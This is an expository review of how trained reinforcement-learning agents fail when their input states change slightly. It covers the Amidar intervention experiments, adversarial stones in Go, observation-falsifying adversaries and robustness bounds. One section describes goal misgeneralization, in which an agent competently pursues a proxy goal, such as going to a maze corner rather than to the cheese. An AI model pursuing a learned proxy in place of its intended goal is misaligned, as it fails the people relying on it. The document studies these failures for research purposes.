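# Failures of trained agents under small semantic changes to their input states

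## Trained agents, their input states and ways to change them

In Amidar, an Atari 2600 game, the player moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it travels along each line segment. The episode ends when the player touches one of five enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play Amidar, then filled in one segment before play began, which brought the level closer to completion. The agent then earned about a tenth of its usual reward.

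The filled segment is a semantic perturbation, a small change to an agent's input that a person would describe in terms of objects, facts or wording. Other examples are removing an enemy and renaming a tool. Researchers use such changes to test how far an agent's competence extends beyond the situations it was trained on. Lee, one of the Amidar researchers, also wanted to use them to explain an agent's decisions, by asking what the agent would do if, say, an enemy were absent from a certain spot (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, dissertation, 2022).

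### Agent, policy, reward and value

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to act through trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an input and chooses an action. Its environment then changes and returns a new input and a reward, a number that rates the resulting situation. The Amidar agent had five movement actions and received a reward of 1 whenever the score went up and 0 otherwise. An agent's policy is the rule that maps its input to an action. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Other agents learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and their training may involve no reward.

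Agents are trained to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run of play, because an agent that took the largest immediate reward at every step would often do badly. Later rewards usually count for less. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of a reinforcement learning tutorial, gives the discounted return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73.

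The value of a state is the average return from that state onward, which depends on the policy followed from there. V_π(s) is the average return the agent will collect if it follows its own policy π from state s, and V*(s) is the average return the best possible policy would collect. The agent's value estimate, V̂(s), is its network's prediction and may be wrong. The agent mispredicts its own return when V̂ differs from V_π, and it plays worse than it could when V_π is below V*. These two faults are closely related in a deep Q-network, the type of agent that Witty and colleagues trained, because the network estimates the return that would follow each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

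The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function R. Many definitions also include the start states and the discount rate. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because of this assumption, an experimenter can start an agent in any state in S, without any history, and the best action is still well defined.

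### Latent state and observation

An agent rarely receives the state itself. OpenAI defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. In Amidar, the latent state includes the positions of the player and enemies and which of the 88 line segments are full. The observation is a stack of four greyscale frames, the current one and the three before it.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of the field, also distinguishes the agent's internal state, which the agent updates from its observations and passes to its policy. If the observation fully reveals the hidden state of the world, all of these can share one symbol and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Otherwise, it is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Authors often blur these distinctions. OpenAI warns that the usual notation has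 the agent acting on a state s when in practice it acts on an observation. "Input state" can therefore refer to either.

An experimenter can change either the game state or the pixels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) represents the system as a chain in which a rendering function F turns the game state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into a score for each action. A change to the game state passes through F, so the agent receives the image that the game would draw for the new state. Changing the pixels directly bypasses F and may produce an image that matches no state of the game. There are far more possible images than possible states, and Witty and colleagues see no reason to expect agents to play well on random configurations of pixels.

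Accessing the latent state takes some engineering because the source code of the Atari games is proprietary. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, called Intervenidar, in which an experimenter can fill segments and place enemies at will. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of Atari games reimplemented for the same purpose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) kept the original games and used their tool HackAtari to overwrite cells of the console's memory during play.

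### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change: the pixels, the game state, or the semantic concepts that the experimenter cares about.

A *distortion* changes only pixels. The standard example is faint noise that an attacker adds to an image to mislead a network. Another is blurring a patch of the screen, which some researchers do to make saliency maps (heat maps of the input regions that most change a network's output when altered).

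A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept of interest. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. If an experimenter flips the wall of bricks from left to right, a tunnel through the bricks is still a tunnel.

A *fat-hand* intervention changes something relevant that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Atrey and colleagues took the name from the literature on causal modelling. In their example, teleporting the player to a new position to isolate the effect of location also changes the player's distance from every enemy.

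Changes can also be classified as meaning-preserving or meaning-altering, which is a slightly different distinction. A meaning-preserving change affects neither the right action nor the prospects of success. A meaning-altering change affects facts that bear on the task, so a competent agent should adapt to it. Distortions preserve meaning as long as a person could still read the screen, while fat-hand changes usually alter it. Semantics-preserving changes can do either. For example, reflecting a whole Breakout frame, including the ball and paddle, keeps the tunnel but alters the meaning, because a paddle that had to move left must now move right.

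The taxonomy also has no obvious place for deliberately altering a concept, such as removing an enemy to see whether the agent stops avoiding it. Filling a segment in Amidar is a change of this kind. It alters meaning because the segment no longer gives a reward and the best route may shift, but a competent player would lose little more than the reward for one segment out of 88. Any fall in performance after a meaning-preserving change counts against the agent, whereas after a meaning-altering change the experimenter still has to show how much reward a competent agent could have earned.

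### Who judges whether a change preserves meaning

Whether an edit to an input state is harmless depends on the task. Recolouring the cars in a road-crossing game does not change the correct action. In Ms. Pac-Man, colour marks the ghosts that the player may eat, so recolouring a ghost could turn an edible ghost into a dangerous one. Atrey and colleagues define an intervention as semantics-preserving only with respect to a stated set of concepts. Sliding the Breakout bricks sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, and somebody has to decide whether that difference matters for the task.

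In the Amidar work, Witty and colleagues chose changes that they judged to be small and that an agent with a general grasp of the game ought to handle. They also trained other agents in each altered setting to estimate the reward attainable there. Without this check, the difficulty of a change is only a matter of the designer's opinion. Even with it, a comparison agent may score poorly because it trained badly rather than because the setting is hard.

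Blüml and colleagues call a variation of a game a simplification if human players' scores hold steady or rise on it. In their online study, participants practised an original Atari game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it under evaluation for 15 more, and then played an altered version for 15. Average scores rose on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. They fell notably on Ms. Pac-Man, where the alteration was a new maze. The researchers suggest that players may have been tired, or may have settled on safe routes that did not work in the new maze. Without the human scores, a designer could easily have missed this problem, because a new maze of the same general kind seems harmless. The scores are still an imperfect measure, since everyone played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice on the original.

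For the board game Go neither judge is good enough. Any added stone is plainly visible, and the best programs play so much better than people that in a complicated position people cannot tell who is ahead. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, therefore appoint a stronger program as "examiner", one that runs 800 search simulations before it rates a position. Two positions s and s′ count as equivalent if the same player is to move and the examiner's estimated win rates differ by no more than a small threshold η:

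|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η

They call an added stone meaningless if, by the same threshold, playing it helps its owner no more than passing. A weaker human verifier should still be able to confirm this, so in Go they add stones only inside territory one side already holds, where people quickly recognise a wasted move.

The examiner is itself a trained network with search, and it may blunder on the positions it has to judge. Lan and colleagues reduce that risk by making it evaluate, in the altered position, the move it rated best in the original. Their equivalence test compares only win rates, and two positions with equal win rates can require different moves. They therefore score the agent's reply by how much it lowers the win rate, not by whether it repeats the move from the original position.

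### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

How unfamiliar a state is to an agent depends on whether the agent could have reached it. Witty and colleagues divide states into three types on this basis, and Lee repeats the division in his dissertation. An on-policy state is one the agent reaches by following its own policy from a normal start. An off-policy state can be reached from a normal start by some other policy, but not by the agent's own. An unreachable state is valid under the rules, but no policy leads to it from a normal start, so an experimenter must create it by intervention.

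Both works illustrate the division with a small grid. The agent starts at a fixed cell and at each step moves one column right, either straight or diagonally up or down. The cells on its learned path are on-policy, and the other cells it could have reached are off-policy. The upper left corner is unreachable because the agent cannot move up without also moving right. An unreachable state can still be easy, since if an experimenter places the agent in that corner, it can reach the goal without difficulty.

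Amidar always begins from the same position with no segment filled, so the altered start in the opening example is unreachable. The Go position with extra stones is reachable, and so off-policy at most, because Lan and colleagues add the stones as two further moves at the end of a game record.

Evaluators can produce off-policy states without modifying a game's internal state. They can have the agent take a few random actions, or give it control midway through a game that a person or another agent began. These states tend to differ from familiar ones in several ways at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. An intervention on the latent state can change one feature and hold the rest fixed. It can also create states that no sequence of actions reaches, so the agent cannot have memorized responses to them, as it may have done for off-policy states it visited while exploring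 during training.

Witty and colleagues call a state reachable only if some policy encounters it with a probability above a small threshold. Lee sets the threshold at zero, so only Lee's definition counts states that arise with a very small probability as reachable. The wider literature also applies "on-policy" and "off-policy" to training algorithms. Murphy classes Q-learning, the method used to train the Amidar agent, as off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. In this sense, the terms describe where the training data come from and imply nothing about the states in a later test.

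### Pixel noise and changed rules

Most research on fooling neural networks has worked with images. The attacker adds noise to the pixel values, within a bound tight enough that a person notices nothing, and often uses the network's own gradients to find the most damaging noise. Witty and colleagues say their work differs in two ways. They did not select their changes to do harm, and they changed the latent state itself, not just the agent's perception of it.

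Only the second difference holds for semantic perturbations in general. Lan and colleagues deliberately search for stones that cause blunders, but the perturbation is still semantic because anyone can point to the added stones. Attacks on text are more like this than like pixel noise. Replacing "terrible" with "awful" in a film review is a visible edit, and people have to judge whether the two words mean the same thing.

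Whether a change is made to the image or to the game's state also affects which explanations of an agent's failure are possible. Atrey and colleagues note that a network's function may not be well defined on images that the rendering process F would never produce. This cannot explain the Amidar agent's failure, because the game itself rendered the filled segment.

Shifting an enemy along its track changes the state, but giving all enemies a new procedure for choosing their turns changes the rules, represented by the transition function T. Witty and colleagues treat a change of rules as a transfer learning problem, in which an agent has to carry what it knows into a new task. They reason that after a change of state the agent can get back to familiar situations as it plays, and its old policy still works there, whereas after a change of rules the best action may be different even in familiar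 situations.

HackAtari includes changes to a game's dynamics as well as changes of state. One variation changes the state by moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels. Others change the dynamics by stopping the cars in Freeway, or by freezing the opponent in Pong whenever the ball travels towards the agent. A person finds the stopped cars easier to deal with. An agent that fails on them may have misinterpreted an unfamiliar scene, or may have interpreted it correctly but followed a policy that suited the old rules.

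## What theory says about behaviour in states never trained on

### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Witty and colleagues define a form of generalization for each of their three types of state. An agent has high *repetition* performance if it does well in on-policy states, high *interpolation* performance if it does well in off-policy states, and high *extrapolation* performance if it does well in unreachable ones. "Doing well" involves two conditions. For repetition, every on-policy state s must satisfy

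|V̂(s) − V_π(s)| < δ and V*(s) − V_π(s) < β

where δ and β are small thresholds. The accuracy condition, on the left, concerns the agent's predictions, and the optimality condition, on the right, concerns its play.

For interpolation and extrapolation, the conditions apply to every action separately. Q_π(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q*(s, a) is the best return possible after that action, and Q̂(s, a) is the network's estimate. For every off-policy or unreachable state and every action,

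|Q̂(s, a) − Q_π(s, a)| < δ and Q*(s, a) − Q_π(s, a) < β

Together, these keep the agent's estimates close to the truth for all actions, including those it would not take. The action with the highest estimate then falls short of the best action by less than 2δ + β.

An agent can earn high rewards even when its value estimates are wrong. If someone adds 100 to every estimate in a Q-network, the agent takes the same actions and earns the same rewards, but its estimates are badly wrong. Reward also doesn't distinguish a good agent from a bad one in a state where even perfect play earns nothing. Both score zero, but the good agent should also estimate a value near zero. Witty and colleagues measure the error of the estimate alongside the reward partly for this reason.

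A high training score therefore establishes rather little. It concerns only repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of these capabilities, and within repetition it concerns only the optimality condition. Even there, it constrains some states more than others. Suppose the agent first reaches state s at step t with probability p. If it switched to perfect play at that moment, its average return from the start state s₀ would rise by γᵗ · p · [V*(s) − V_π(s)]. That rise cannot exceed the agent's total shortfall, so

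γᵗ · p · [V*(s) − V_π(s)] ≤ V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀)

A near-perfect score requires near-perfect play in states that the agent reaches early and often. This requirement weakens as p shrinks. When p is zero, as it is for unreachable states and for off-policy states that the agent never enters, the left-hand side is zero no matter how badly the agent would play there.

Good results in off-policy states are not conclusive either, since the agent may have memorized them while exploring. An agent could keep a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, and explore until the entries for every reachable state are correct. It would then meet the definitions of repetition and interpolation, although few people would say that it generalizes. Of the three definitions, only extrapolation excludes it. Witty and colleagues consider extrapolation possible, citing a 2017 result by Kansky and colleagues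 in which agents with a suitable representation of the game performed well under similar conditions, though those agents did not learn from raw pixels with a deep network.

### Why reward leaves untrained states undetermined

Reinforcement learning favours one policy over another only when the two collect different rewards. If two policies choose the same action in every state that occurs in training, they collect the same rewards, and more training of the same kind gives no reason to prefer either.

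In a constructed example, a ball arrives at one of five heights, each equally often, and the agent must move its paddle to that height to catch it. The opponent's paddle is also on the screen, and in training it always matches the height of the ball. Policy A moves to the height of the ball and policy B moves to the height of the opponent's paddle, so both catch every ball in training. The opponent's paddle is then frozen at height 3. This change preserves meaning, because the agent still has to go where the ball is. Policy A still catches every ball, but policy B goes to height 3 every time and catches only one ball in five.

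The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle can combine in 25 ways, and training covers only the five in which they match. The reward does not restrict what a policy does in the other 20. With five possible moves in each, 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion, score 100% in training, but only one of them catches the ball in all 25 combinations. The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not what makes it right. Agents trained on the real Pong appear to rely on a similar shortcut.

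Trained policies with equal scores can differ in this way too. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines agents trained with a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how events unfold over time. In one task, three training mechanisms all produced policies with the same return, and the policies that satisfied the specification reached the goal without falling into a hole. Some of them satisfied a "reset" requirement only because they never entered the situation where it applied, while others entered that situation and complied. The map did not force agents to avoid the situation, since a route through it earned the same return. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which agents had learned to meet the requirement.

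Sometimes the agent's own behaviour creates the misleading correlation. Suau and colleagues called this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023) and showed that an agent that keeps following the same trajectories can develop habits that fail once it leaves them. For example, an Amidar player that always fills the segments in the same order could work out which are full from its own position alone, but this would fail as soon as someone filled a segment out of order. *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses the term out-of-trajectory generalization for the ability to cope with other trajectories in the same environment, which is close to what Witty and colleagues call interpolation. The 2025 paper lists five earlier studies as evidence of policy confounding, and distinguishes it from similar faults in agents that learn by imitation, where the spurious correlations come from the demonstrations rather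 than the agent's own behaviour.

### When revealing cases are rare

In the ball game, policies A and B are exactly tied because the ball and the paddle never separate in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what happens when training does include cases that distinguish such policies, but only rarely. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it leads to the same behaviour as "go to the cheese" in most mazes. If the cheese were elsewhere, a mouse that had learned the proxy would still navigate competently, but it would go to the corner. They call this failure goal misgeneralization.

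Their theorem concerns the average return over a fixed set of training levels, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call a level revealing if pursuing the proxy there can lower the return by more than C, and let α be the fraction of training levels that are revealing. In the other training levels, the best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the true goal. Because training is never perfect, suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a fraction β of the deployment levels are revealing (this β is unrelated to the threshold above), that policy's average return there is more than βC below the best possible.

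The proxy policy has zero loss in ordinary levels and a loss of at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average training loss is at most α. In the ball game, if the opponent's paddle stayed at height 3 in 1% of training rounds, policy B would catch 99.2% of the balls. A training run that stops once the agent catches more than 99% could therefore end with policy B.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also propose having an adversary choose the training levels instead of fixing them. The adversary chooses the levels where the current policy has the greatest regret, which is the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the policy earns there. A policy that pursues the proxy has high regret in the revealing levels, so the adversary will find them. Because the agent observes which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy whose worst-case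 regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is therefore also within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels.

This guarantee holds only for changes that the designer's set of levels includes, and only if the reward is correct in those rare levels. Existing training methods only approximate the remedy. In the grid-world experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, they produced less goal misgeneralization than standard training but did not always prevent it.

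### A table of values that is wrong about a wall

None of this requires a neural network. Lee trained a table-based agent on the right-moving GridWorld that illustrated the three types of state. The grid has 25 columns and 16 rows, with a wall in column 13 from row 1 to row 12. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for reaching certain cells on the way, spaced three columns and three rows apart.

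The agent learns by tabular Q-learning. When it takes action a in cell s, receives reward r and arrives in cell s′, the algorithm moves the entry Q̂(s, a) part of the way towards

r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next cell. No other entry changes. Information about the goal therefore spreads backwards through the table one cell at a time, along routes that the agent has travelled.

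Lee tracked the table over 11,920 episodes. The agent learned the best path from the start, so by its score it had solved the task. Lee then compared its policy with the optimal one at four cells. The two policies gave the same result at State 1, which is on-policy. At the off-policy State 2, the optimal policy reaches the goal but the learned policy does not. Neither policy reaches it from State 3, which is also off-policy.

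Suppose someone tries to explain how the wall affects the agent's prospects by comparing its chances at State 2 and State 3. Under the optimal policy, the agent can still reach the goal from State 2 but not from State 3. Under the learned policy, it fails from both, so the comparison shows no difference. This correctly predicts what this particular agent would do, but it misdescribes the wall's effect because the goal is still reachable from State 2. The agent's score would not reveal the error, because its normal path never passes through either state.

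State 4 is unreachable, so Q-learning never updates the state's values. Lee points out that if the agent had also trained from start positions that included State 4, those values would be different, and so would any explanation that used them.

Lee's formal definition of reachability contains a slip. He builds up the reachable states step by step, where S₀ is the set of start states and S_t contains the states that the agent can occupy after t steps. As printed, a state belongs to S_t only if *every* state in S_{t−1} leads to it under *every* action. In the GridWorld, the three moves from the start cell lead to three different cells, so no cell would qualify for S₁. The definition should require only *some* earlier state and *some* action:

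S_t = {s : T(s_p, a, s) > 0 for some s_p in S_{t−1} and some a in A}

Lee's examples all follow this corrected version.

### Weak policies and weak networks

Lee's agent failed because its policy was not optimal away from its usual path. Even an optimal policy can fail if the agent receives a false report of its state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to study this. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with an adversary ν and a set B(s) of permitted false reports for each state s. When the true state is s, the agent observes ν(s), a member of B(s), and chooses its action from that report, but the next state depends on that action and on s. In one of the paper's examples, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position and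 drives into a wall.

In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, the optimal policy takes one action in state 1 and a different action in states 2 and 3. The adversary reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the agent always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A random policy does worse without the adversary, but it ignores the reports and so still earns some reward under attack. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, against the worst adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state, because doing better in one state can require doing worse in another.

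The same paper gives an upper limit on the damage. The loss in value is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest possible reward and D measures how far a permitted false report can shift the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of R_max · D is 182. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 in total, so the limit is informative only when D is below about 0.055. A deep Q-network chooses one action with certainty, so if a false report changes that action at all, D equals 1 and the limit is useless. For such agents, the bound is helpful only as a reason to train networks whose choices stay the same under small changes.

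*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a grid with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1. The agent follows an optimal policy, computed exactly and without a neural network, and reaches the target. An adversary that shifts the agent's observed position to an adjacent cell can make it hit a trap repeatedly, and the losses grow without limit if later rewards are not discounted.

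The researchers find the most damaging adversary by treating the fixed agent as part of the environment. The adversary's actions are the false positions it can report, and its reward is the agent's loss. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which standard methods can solve. Against a fixed adversary, the agent can defend itself by using its earlier observations and moves, which carry information about its true position.

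On this basis, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses in their 2021 paper. The function approximator, usually a neural network, may extract the wrong features from its input, such as the wrong position or speed of the ball in Pong. The policy itself may also be fragile even if the features are perfect, as in the grid example. They think the network is probably the main source of weakness in Atari games.

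The grid example does not apply to changes in the latent state. An optimal policy is, by definition, optimal in every state. If an experimenter fills a segment in Amidar and the game draws the new state correctly, an agent with an optimal policy would play as well as possible from there. If a trained agent plays badly after such a change, its learned policy is not optimal in that state, and an incorrect observation cannot explain the failure.

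A similar argument applies to false reports of the state that leave the right action unchanged. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if every permitted false report has the same best actions as the true state, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one, because it still chooses a best action when it is mistaken about the state. They argue that exceptions are rare when states vary continuously and the changes are small, since exceptions mostly occur close to points where the best action switches. That argument does not cover a coarse grid, where the best move often differs between neighbouring cells.

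Li and colleagues also explain how an agent can perform well and still fail when its input changes slightly. Standard training reduces the average error of the value estimates. In one constructed problem, they show that this average can be arbitrarily small, with the agent choosing wrongly in only a tiny fraction of states, while almost every state has a neighbour in that fraction. This can happen because the errors can lie in very thin slices spread throughout the state space. If training instead keeps the largest error small, the vulnerable states in the same problem shrink to a narrow band. However, these neighbours are defined by numerical distance, and a small semantic change, such as removing an enemy, can alter many pixels at once.

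### How limited training hides part of the task

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that when an agent trains in some environments and then acts in others, its limited training leaves it uncertain about the environment it is in, even if it observes the full state. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy, although it was worse in every training zoo.

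Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 images of clothing. For each image, the agent guessed the type of item until it was right or had used 20 guesses, with a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. This behaviour follows from the training problem, in which the picture determines the answer, so the best policy always gives the same response to the same picture. An agent that crossed off wrong answers and tried the next most likely one did equally well in training but better on new images, where it could make at most nine mistakes because there were only ten possible labels.

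The formal version starts from the training data D and a probability distribution P(M | D) over the decision processes M that might be the true one. At the start of each episode, nature draws one M from this distribution. The agent observes the current state but not which M it is in, so the problem is partially observable. Ghosh and colleagues call it an *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part is something that the agent does not know about its environment. Its return in this problem is

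J(π) = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M. If the initial assumptions about which environments are likely are correct, this equals the return the agent should expect at test time. The best policy then usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode provides evidence about which M applies. An agent without memory usually does best by choosing partly at random.

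A policy can be optimal in most of the possible environments and still have a negative average return. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of environments and −100 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of environments but loses reward on average, and an agent that takes it only half the time loses half as much. Now suppose there are two equally likely environments. One action gives 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always gives 0. The third action is best for an agent without memory, although it is not optimal in either environment.

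One reading of the ball game is that the training data fit two sets of rules equally well, one that rewards matching the ball and one that rewards matching the opponent's paddle. An agent with memory could follow the ball at first and switch to the paddle if it kept losing points, but an agent that has settled on one rule has no reason to switch.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the theory on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. They trained four linked policies on different subsets of the training levels, as a rough way of representing the uncertainty. With 200 training levels, the four policies together did better on new levels than a standard agent in three of four games and equally well in the fourth. This suggests that uncertainty about the environment causes part of the problem. However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. An experimenter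 who removes an enemy or fills a segment may create a state that no such generator would produce.

### What the theory leaves open

These results show that failures can occur, but not how often trained agents fail. Ghosh and colleagues and Li and colleagues construct problems in which failures occur, and both papers by Zhang and colleagues assume the worst possible adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they study whether goal misgeneralization is possible and do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some policies rather than others. In the ball game, that tendency would determine which of the 95 trillion perfect-scoring policies an agent learned, and it might well favour the one that follows the ball.

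Policies trained under identical conditions can also behave in qualitatively different ways, as *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A prediction would therefore have to cover the range of agents that the same training could produce.

The theory also cannot predict which changes a given agent will handle. An Amidar agent with a given training score might cope with a missing enemy but fail when a segment is already full, or the reverse. A failure rate is meaningful only once someone specifies which changes to count. Normal play cannot reach these states, so it provides no basis for deciding how common each should be, and the experimenter has to choose which to test.

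## Changing one feature at a time in the game Amidar

The Amidar experiment began as an attempt to explain an agent's moves. In *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, a set of slides on his project with Witty and Lee, Littman recalls that the team expected the agent to avoid enemies and seek out unfilled segments. They planned to confirm this by changing the game and watching how the agent responded, but by the end they wondered whether any explanation was possible.

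Researchers had already tested agents in unusual positions that ordinary play can produce, but Witty and colleagues knew of no earlier tests in states that the rules allow and play cannot reach. They tested deep Q-networks from 2018, and the figures below describe that generation of agents.

### The simulator and the baseline agent

Amidar always starts the same way and involves no chance, so the same moves always produce the same result. The five enemies travel at a constant speed along a fixed track, and Intervenidar, the team's simulator, moves them by a timetable that gives each enemy's position at each time step, whatever the player does. In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short workshop version of the study, Witty, Lee and colleagues call the unmodified simulator a "nearly faithful replica" of the original. Small differences from the original matter little because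 the control condition also ran in the simulator.

If the agent takes over a person's game at step 500 and plays badly, the cause could be the player's unfamiliar position or the different set of filled segments. The enemies are where the timetable always puts them at step 500. In Intervenidar, an experimenter can move the player or fill a segment while leaving everything else unchanged, and so test each difference separately. The experimenter also has to edit the game to test how the agent copes with a displaced or missing enemy, because the timetable keeps either from occurring in ordinary play.

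The baseline agent combined three refinements of the deep Q-network that were standard at the time. Its "dueling" network estimates how good a state is separately from how much each action adds. Double Q-learning counteracts Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Prioritized replay makes the agent train more often on the past moments it predicted worst. The agent's reward levelled off after about 50 million training actions.

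### The tests

For the off-policy tests, the agent faced states from 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps into a game. These states came from three sources:

- *Human starts.* Four people played 30 games each. The researchers picked 75 action sequences that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took nine states from each, or 675 in all.
- *Agent swaps.* Another trained agent played the first part of the game. The team used five agents that differed in their training or network design, and tested each of them only on states from the other four.
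- *Random actions.* The agent played the first part itself, then took 10 or 20 random actions before it resumed normal play.

For the unreachable states, the team edited the game before the first move, in one of five ways:

- *Enemies removed.* Between one and four of the five enemies disappear, chosen at random.
- *Enemy shifted.* One random enemy starts between 1 and 20 steps further along its path.
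- *Segment added.* The board gains one new vertical segment in a random place.
- *Segments filled.* Between one and four segments, none of them adjacent, are already full.
- *Random start.* The player begins on a random free tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy.

Witty and colleagues chose these edits because they affect the two basic parts of the game, avoiding enemies and covering the board. They advise other experimenters to base the kind and size of each change on the variation they expect the agent to encounter in use.

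### Two measures

Total accumulated reward (TAR) is the average sum of rewards that the agent collects from state s onward when it follows its policy π:

TAR_π(s) = average of R(s₁) + R(s₂) + R(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s. Later rewards count in full, with no discount. Value estimate error (VEE) is the network's estimate minus the return the agent really obtains:

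VEE_π(s) = V̂(s) − V_π(s)

A positive error means that the network overestimated the return. For example, if it predicts a return of 8 and the agent collects 3, the error is +5. In his dissertation, Lee subtracts the prediction from the return, which would give −5 here. He also renames TAR the "expected discounted return", although his formula for it contains no discount.

### What happened to the agent's reward

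The paper shows most of its results as bar charts. Lee (2020) gives the numbers behind them in his thesis proposal, *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent*. The table below expresses every reward as a percentage of what the baseline agent earned in the unmodified game. The last column gives the baseline agent's average overestimate of value, divided by the reward it earned in that test. The percentages for agents trained on the altered game come from the paper.

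| Test | Baseline agent | Agent trained with 50 random opening actions | Agent trained on the altered game | Baseline's overestimate ÷ its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game | 100 | 106 | – | about 0 |
| 10 random actions | 100 | 113 | – | 0.01 |
| 20 random actions | 94 | 112 | – | 0.03 |
| Agent swaps | 15 | 24 | – | 0.31 |
| Human starts | 9 | 13 | – | 0.67 |
| Segment added | 62 | 77 | 94 | 0.01 |
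| Enemies removed | 38 | 66 | 14 | 0.08 |
| Enemy shifted | 35 | 62 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Segments filled | 10 | 19 | 77 | 0.49 |
| Random start | 6 | 12 | 90 | 1.43 |

The baseline agent did worst when segments were already full or the player started somewhere new. In these games, the agent mostly stood still and often failed to complete a single segment before the game ended. A policy of this kind can easily get stuck because it chooses its action from the last four frames alone, and while the player stands still, little in those frames changes except the passing enemies.

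Human starts and agent swaps lowered the agent's reward more than three of the five edits did, even though the agent could have reached those states itself. The tests therefore cannot be ranked by difficulty according to whether the agent could reach their states. The enemies move on a timetable, so in a game that someone else began, they are where the agent has always met them at that step, but the player's position and the pattern of full segments are new. These two features may explain the drop, because the controlled tests changed them separately and either change alone cut the reward to a tenth or less.

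Two cautions apply to the off-policy figures. When the agent takes over a game from a person or another agent, some segments are already full and give no more reward. The team trained no comparison agents for these tests, so nobody knows how much reward was still available. The figures of 100% and 94% after random actions presumably include reward from the agent's earlier play, because little of a board's reward should remain after hundreds of steps of good play.

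### Overestimated values and unfamiliar representations

In the unmodified game, the network's errors in estimating state value were small and split about equally between overestimates and underestimates. In every off-policy and unreachable test, it overestimated on average, despite double Q-learning, which is meant to reduce overestimation. The overestimates were largest where the reward was lowest. Witty and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to estimate the value of a state.

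The measure itself produces part of this relation. When an agent plays badly, V_π falls, and the error grows unless the network lowers its estimate to match. Dividing the error by the reward sharpens the contrast, because the same error is a larger fraction of a small reward. Measured against the normal game's reward instead, the average overestimate is roughly 0.6% with an added segment, 3% with enemies removed or shifted, 5% with filled segments and 9% with a random start. The errors still grow as the reward falls, but much less steeply. The figures do show that the network failed to lower its estimates enough when the agent was about to fail.

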